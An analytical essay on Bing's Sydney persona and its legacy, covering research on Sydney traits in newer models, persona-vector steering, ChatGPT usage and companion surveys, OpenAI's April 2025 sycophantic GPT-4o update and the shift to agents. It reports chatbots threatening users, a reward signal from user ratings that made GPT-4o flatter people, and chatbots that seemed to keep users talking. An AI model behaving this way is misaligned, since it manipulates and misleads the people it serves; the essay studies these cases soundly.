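Signs of this appeared in 2024. On 2 August a Twitter user, xlr8harder, showed the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B producing a rant about Kevin Roose in Sydney's manner. Meta had no part in Bing Chat, so its model must have picked up the character from text. Roose had also found that chatbots from several companies seemed hostile to him because of his article, and at the end of August he published an account of his efforts to repair his "tainted reputation". Microsoft's Copilot is weaker evidence, because users who got it to threaten people in February 2024 may have been reaching the old model rather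 than a copy learned from the web.

The fullest test so far is in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026), by Milička and Bednářová, two linguists at Charles University in Prague. They had 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta write fairy tales under three conditions. The first had no system prompt. The second, Classic Sydney, used the system prompt that leaked from Bing in 2023. The third, Memetic Sydney, used only the words "You are Sydney", so anything Sydney-like in the tales would have to come from training data.

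Each request was for a very long children's story about two animals, with a hidden meaning. The six topics included the coexistence of humans and AI, the ideal relationship between two AIs, and "your situation", which let the persona talk about itself indirectly. Seven animals made 21 pairs, so the full design came to 4,536 texts, and the collection has about six million words. The paper's list of models has only 11 entries, and one gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the technical identifier of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so two models may have been combined.

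The long Bing prompt caused the most trouble. Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests under it, and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet said that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the story anyway. As Classic Sydney, all the models wrote shorter texts and had difficulty with the topic of the persona's own situation. But Claude 3 Opus also played Sydney "without restrictions", presumably under the short prompt.

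The finding most relevant to Gwern's prediction is that newer models can reproduce Sydney's repetitive style. The original Sydney repeated short, nearly identical sentences, as in the replies Deepa Gupta posted from India. Milička and Bednářová think a badly chosen sampling method, the procedure for picking each next word, probably caused this in 2023. The newer models don't have this fault, but the researchers found the same habit in Memetic Sydney's stories. In Claude 4.5 Sonnet's tale about a turtle and a hedgehog, the hedgehog admits, "I'm overwhelmed. I'm scattered. I'm insecure. I need to slow down." If they are right about the cause, a technical fault in one product has become a character trait that other companies' models can reproduce.

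They offer this as an example and did not count how often it happens. Models also write in parallel phrases when Sydney isn't mentioned, and the paper does not establish whether the two Sydneys are closer to each other than to the default persona. Threats are also unlikely to appear in fables for children. The Classic condition does not recreate the Bing Chat of 2023, since the early versions of GPT-4 are no longer available and Parakhin had hinted that the real prompt contained sample exchanges missing from the leak. The corpus supports the prediction that Sydney's manner would survive in training data, but it does not show whether the hostility survived too.

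Some of the other patterns have little to do with Sydney. Older models often named their animals Pip. When a story included an octopus, it tended to stand for the AI and was sometimes called Loom.

### Personas inside the model, and Thompson's influence

Text can show only which character a model is playing. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, looked for the character in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They asked a model the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to be malicious and to be kind. They then subtracted the average activations for one set of answers from the average for the other, which gave a direction that corresponded to the trait. They did this for malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up, using two small open models.

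Adding the direction to the activations while the model wrote made the trait stronger, and subtracting it made the trait weaker. The activations also gave some warning of a change in character before the model wrote its answer. A less obvious result was that adding the malicious direction while fine-tuning a model on bad examples made it less malicious than it would have been otherwise, apparently because training no longer needed to shift the model that way.

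This offers a practical way to select a character, as janus hoped would be possible, at least for single traits. It fits less well with the idea of separate basins, because the researchers could turn a trait up or down gradually. Sydney's character also involved more than one trait, and it declared love and made threats in the same voice.

*Persona Vectors* mentions Bing Chat's threats as an example of what can go wrong, but its method comes from earlier work on steering models through their activations and owes little to janus or Thompson. Shanahan and colleagues took the idea of a model as a simulator of many characters from janus's essay "Simulators", which appeared in September 2022, five months before Sydney became public. Milička and Bednářová cite Shanahan, Hubinger and Roose. Neither their paper nor Shanahan's cites Thompson.

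Gwern's *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory*, a list of several dozen writings about the persona, includes "From Bing to Sydney", so people who follow the subject know of it. The essay appears to have had little effect on research, however. Thompson introduced janus's idea to readers who follow the technology business, few of whom would have come across it on an alignment forum at the time.

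## Whether personality became the product

Thompson's commercial argument contains four claims that later events can test: people want a chatbot with a personality, they want it more than they want information, large companies would avoid selling one, and some other company would sell it instead. His only evidence was ChatGPT's early growth and his own evening with Sydney. Microsoft had usage records and published a little of that data the same week.

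### Microsoft's first week

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first seven days of testing, reported a 71% approval rate for the AI-written answers, based on users clicking a thumbs up. Microsoft also listed "social entertainment" among the uses of chat and admitted it had not fully envisioned this use. A few people had chatted for two hours. Microsoft said the tone tended to go wrong after 15 or more questions, and that most users would never get that far.

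Mikhail Parakhin, a Bing executive, had said that most conversations lasted only one to three turns. When he asked his Twitter followers about the new limits, 94% of the 64 people who answered wanted sessions of more than six turns. Neither his followers nor Thompson were typical users.

These figures are weak evidence. A thumbs up could be for a correct answer or a charming one, and many people who left after two questions had probably never seen the Sydney persona, which Thompson had to coax out. Still, the figures suggest a small group of enthusiasts and a much larger group who asked something and left.

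Parakhin supported Thompson on one point, saying that his team could make Bing creative or keep it close to the search results, but found it very hard to do both. By 1 March most users could choose between a Creative and a Precise mode, which is close to Thompson's view that Microsoft had combined two products in one.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

In September 2025, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard published much better evidence in "How People Use ChatGPT". They sampled 1.58 million messages that logged-in adults on consumer plans had sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to the summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Deming explained in his newsletter, forklightning, that a language model sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and that the team checked its sorting against human judgements of a public set of chats.

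Practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan, made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1%, and seeking information 21.3%. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, and games and role-play, the category nearest to what Thompson did with Sydney, made up 0.4%. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* notes that the 0.4% would include any "AI girlfriend". Deming used these numbers to reject a Harvard Business Review article's claim that therapy and companionship were the top use of generative AI. That article relied on posts in online forums, where people are more likely to describe an intimate conversation than a request to shorten an email.

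The 1.9% of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal matters would still be nearly 50 million a day. This estimate is based on Deming's figure of more than 260 million learning-related messages a day, or 10.2% of the total.

The study counts against the strong form of Thompson's claim, that people come for the character and care much less about the content. It is less decisive about the weaker claim that character is part of the appeal, because the topic of a message doesn't show why the person chose a chatbot. Deming distinguishes practical guidance from web search because the chatbot can adapt its advice as the user replies. Someone who prefers such guidance to a page of links may be responding partly to the chatbot's manner. Thompson's remark about learning from people who are often wrong fits tutoring better than search.

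Newer figures suggest people are confiding in ChatGPT more. OpenAI sorts messages by intent into asking (for information or advice), doing (having ChatGPT produce something) and expressing (sharing views or feelings without wanting either). *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 study, put the shares at 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) quotes later global figures from OpenAI of 42.1%, 39.8% and 18.1%. If OpenAI measured intent the same way both times, the share of expressing has risen and the share of asking has fallen by almost as much.

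The Australian data show how much the choice of sample matters. Self-expression made up less than 10% of conversations for most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. But these conversations come from WildChat, which gave people free access to chatbots if they agreed to share their transcripts. The rise may reflect a change in who used the service as much as a change in how people used it.

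Roy Chowdhury and Garimella avoided that problem in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) by following the same people over time. They paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Expressive conversations grew to roughly a fifth of the total in every country. Among 449 long-term users, the expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The participants were mostly young men who did paid tasks online, so the shares do not represent whole countries, but the arrival of new kinds of users can't easily explain the change within individuals.

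One of the researchers then read 100 expressive conversations from each country. Hardly any consisted only of feelings. An Indian user in their early twenties described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. Others listed symptoms before asking about a medicine. Such conversations make it hard to rank personality against information, as Thompson did, because these users wanted both a listener and an answer.

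### Companions

Surveys count people instead of messages and produce much larger numbers. In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, those who had used it as a companion most often gave the relationship a medium rating, although almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

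Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. The results are also a limited test of Thompson's claim, because they do not distinguish people who tried an AI companion for one evening from people who talk to one every night, and the researchers did not ask respondents what they would give up to keep their companion.

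Findings for adults in the United States are similar. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of those who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. It surveyed 1,000 of these users in May, and 31% considered an AI a friend, but 59% would rather talk with friends or family, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. Shimabukuro (2026) reports from the same survey that 35% said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and 27% said it at times seemed to want to keep them talking.

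Young Europeans confide in chatbots even more readily. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* describes a poll of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four countries. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, and 51% found it easy to talk about mental health with one, compared with 49% for a healthcare professional and 68% for friends.

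Thompson expected a new kind of product to meet this demand, but for the most part that didn't happen. Of the companion users in the Elon survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI, an app built for talking to invented characters. The specialised apps do attract different users. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users came mainly for companionship, while 13 of 15 ChatGPT users treated it as a tool. But ChatGPT has so many more users that the minority who use it for companionship outnumber all the users of a companion app.

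### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and it began to flatter its users. Social media filled with terrible ideas that ChatGPT had called genius, and observers worried that it would endorse the delusions of mentally ill people. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the everyday use of AI, observed in One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* that people reacted "as if a friend had suddenly started acting strange". OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

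Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's unusually detailed explanation at length. OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals, and the April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. The new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

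OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and afterwards promised to treat personality problems as a reason to hold back a release, as it already did with other safety risks. It also acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

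The episode supports Thompson up to a point. When people judge one answer at a time, they do choose style over substance. Mollick gives an example from LM Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Asked for a riddle whose answer was 3.145, a special version of Meta's Llama 4 wrote a long, flattering reply full of emoji, with a riddle that made no sense. The tester preferred it to a dull but correct answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But people's liking for this style didn't last through a weekend of constant praise from ChatGPT. Ratings of single answers, including Microsoft's 71%, are therefore a poor guide to which chatbot people will want to keep talking to.

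The flattering chatbot was also nearly the opposite of Sydney. Thompson had most enjoyed Sydney telling him that he was not a good person, and a company that trains its chatbot on customers' approval is unlikely to produce one that says such things.

### The removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were upset. Some described losing a friend or partner, while others missed the way the old model wrote or had built their work around it. Within about a day, Sam Altman said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and OpenAI soon adjusted GPT-5 to be warmer.

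This episode fits Thompson's claim better than any other. OpenAI was offering a more capable model that made fewer factual errors, but these users wanted the old one for its manner and were willing to pay for it. Posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum suggest that people seeking companionship care most about personality. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that "personality" was among the words that most clearly separated posts about companionship from posts about therapy.

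It is much less clear how many of them there were. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Free users could not choose it, so if the company counted them, the share among subscribers was higher. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people, which is plenty for a business.

### Characters by design

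By 2024, companies were deliberately designing personalities. In a June 2024 post, "Claude's Character", Anthropic said it had started training for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness with Claude 3. The model wrote messages that a user might send on a subject relevant to a trait, produced several replies in keeping with its intended character, and ranked them by how well they matched it. Anthropic then used the rankings for further training. Researchers chose the traits and checked how each one changed the model's behaviour, but people did not rate individual replies.

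Anthropic wanted Claude to be willing to disagree with people, as Sydney was when it insisted on its right to disagree with Thompson. But the post treats an excessive desire to be engaging as a character flaw, whereas Sydney impressed Thompson because it was so engrossing. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude, which explains the values and character it is aiming for and why. OpenAI has gone further in letting users choose. GPT-5 came with optional personalities, including a cynic and a listener, and later versions added more.

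These personalities are settings on a product that behaves much the same underneath. A user who picks the cynic gets dry remarks but can still expect help with a tax return. Sydney might refuse to go on, or declare its love in the middle of a conversation about something else, and nobody at Microsoft had decided that it should. Thompson's "Sydney unleashed" would have kept that unpredictability, which the large companies have worked to remove.

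Thompson was right that Microsoft and Google would back away from Sydney, but large companies did not give up on personality. Mollick wrote in 2025 that getting a model's "vibes" right had become economically valuable even for laboratories that did not want to make it extremely engaging. Other companies were less cautious. Replika had been selling companionship since before Sydney, and in July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added Ani, a flirtatious animated character, to its chatbot Grok. Ani is closer to Samantha in *Her* than anything Microsoft has offered. But xAI designed Ani to please the user, and it seems unlikely that a company would sell a companion that might block customers for calling it a girl.

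### From chat to agents

In 2026 OpenAI began to bet on agents instead, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its Codex had started as an agent for programmers. Gruber (2026) quotes a Wired report of 15 May that OpenAI was putting ChatGPT, Codex and its service for developers under one product team. Siegler's *Chat is dead* takes its title from a senior OpenAI employee's remark to the Financial Times.

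On 9 July OpenAI folded Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, where it appeared beside the Chat and Work panels on every plan, including the free one. Vaughan (2026), in *The Super App Gambit*, said this distributed Codex to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users but did not improve the product. Thompson had imagined a chatbot that attracted users by tailoring everything to them. Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp* reports, however, that OpenAI decided after some debate that the new agent would not rely heavily on what ChatGPT had learned about a person from years of conversation unless the person asked it to.

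OpenAI's new app, which merged two separate apps, drew complaints. Siegler, in a passage that Gruber quotes, had only wanted chat back at the front, and by 17 July OpenAI had put it there. Siegler found the app usable again and no longer a "confusing mess of ideas". Gruber, who had enjoyed Thompson's transcripts in 2023, thought Siegler was too easy on OpenAI and saw nothing wrong with the two separate apps.

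OpenAI's own data do not show that chat is dead. According to its *From asking to doing* (August 2026), people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or perform a task at work as outside it, but outside work, asking is still the largest category. The overall share of doing was about 40% both in the 2025 study and in the later figures that Ma and colleagues quote. But these figures would not capture much of any move to agents, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out Codex and business accounts. The Financial Times described the overhaul as a route to higher-margin products before OpenAI sells shares to the public. That is a good reason to favour agents, regardless of how most people prefer to use a chatbot outside work.

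In his Stratechery Update of 14 July 2026, Thompson asked whether OpenAI was abandoning the chat category it had pioneered. At the end of September he applied his aggregation theory to agents, calling them "the ultimate Aggregators", and said that providing them was the biggest prize in technology. He also thought that Meta had a chance to win the consumer market for agents and would make a big mistake if it pursued businesses instead.

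Thompson's published summaries of these pieces don't mention Sydney or companions. They are about which company will control access to customers. An agent that shops and writes code could still have as much personality as a chatbot, and in the summaries he neither retracts nor defends what he wrote in 2023.
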